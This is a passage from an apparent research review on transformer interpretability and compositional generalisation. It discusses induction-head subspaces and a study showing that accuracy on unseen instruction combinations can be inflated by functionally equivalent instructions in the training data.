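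A two-layer model with one head per layer was trained to continue a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens. In the training sequences, some tokens were much more common than others. The test for generalisation used segments of 25 tokens in which all tokens were equally likely. At around 2,000 training steps, the subspace-matching score jumped and the model began to copy the unfamiliar sequences. A one-layer model never learned to copy them. When the repeated training segments came from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the two-layer model did not learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise the segments if the pool was small.

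Like the phase change that Olsson and colleagues described, this is a coincidence in timing. Song and colleagues have more direct evidence from pretrained models such as GPT-2. They combined the QK matrices of several induction heads and extracted the directions that these heads read most strongly, 50 of them in GPT-2. They then edited a quarter of the model's heads. Copying accuracy fell sharply when the edited heads could no longer read the 50 directions, but only slightly when they could read nothing else. The second result is more informative, because removing what induction heads read most strongly is bound to harm copying, but it was not obvious that such a small part of the residual stream would be enough.

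These experiments support the idea that many previous-token heads and induction heads pass information through the same few directions. They don't show that the model's vectors for phrases are compositional. Copying an unfamiliar sequence requires applying one rule to new tokens, whereas compositional generalisation usually means combining several familiar operations in a new way.

### When unseen combinations are not really new

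All these comparisons use accuracy on new combinations to judge the scores. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a model may not need to combine anything to reach high accuracy on such combinations.

Pruthi and colleagues give their models a list of operations and a string of six letters, and the models have to output the result. For example, one operation sorts the letters and another returns the most frequent letter. "Sort, then take the most frequent letter" and "take the most frequent letter, then sort" are different instructions with the same result. The researchers call such instructions composition equivalent. A model that has learned the first in training can answer the second without working through the two steps, just by matching it to the instruction it learned.

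To rule this out, the researchers replaced the operations with six random one-to-one lookup tables, for which no two instructions gave the same results. "Direct" models, which output only the final answer, got 0% of the held-out instructions right, even with just two operations. When the researchers added an operation that does nothing, direct models became nearly perfect. Inserting this operation in different places creates many instructions with identical results, so the training data contained an equivalent for most test instructions.

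They then went back to the operations on letters and varied how many of the test instructions had an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy rose with the share of such instructions. The result also depended on how strictly they defined equivalence:

| Results must agree on at least | Accuracy with no shared equivalents | Accuracy with all equivalents shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 0.04 | 0.70 |
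| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

A researcher who used the 95% threshold to remove only nearly identical instructions from the training data would still have found an accuracy of 0.84, which would have looked like convincing evidence of compositional generalisation. At the strictest threshold, 1%, almost none of that accuracy remains. This threshold may remove more than shortcuts, since it also makes the test instructions less similar to the training instructions in general. But the lookup tables, where no equivalents exist, lead to the same conclusion.

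Low accuracy is also ambiguous. Models did worse on tests that put an operation in a position, or next to another operation, where it had rarely appeared in training. A model that can combine operations in more familiar arrangements may therefore still fail because it has never seen a particular operation come first.

Models that wrote down the result of each operation before moving on did much better. They were nearly perfect on new instructions of the same length, even with the lookup tables. Here accuracy is good evidence that the model applies the operations one after another, because it had no equivalent to use instead. But this computation is spread over many output tokens, so accuracy doesn't show that the model can combine the operations internally before it produces a single answer.

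Most of these experiments used small transformers, but Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern when Llama 3 8B predicted the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning helped much more on a program if the training data included other programs that did the same thing. This remained true when the researchers replaced function names with random strings, so the model wasn't just recognising names. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, because they couldn't control how real programs differ or what the model had seen before.

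Before using accuracy as evidence of compositional computation, a researcher therefore has to check that the overall function of a test combination is new, and not just the order of its parts. The same applies to any score validated against accuracy. For example, the list task that Murty and colleagues used includes a "copy" operation, which presumably leaves a list unchanged, like the empty operation that made the direct models look so capable. Pruthi and colleagues tested only operations applied in sequence, so it is an open question whether equivalences also inflate results on tasks with nested structure, such as translating sentences into logical formulas.
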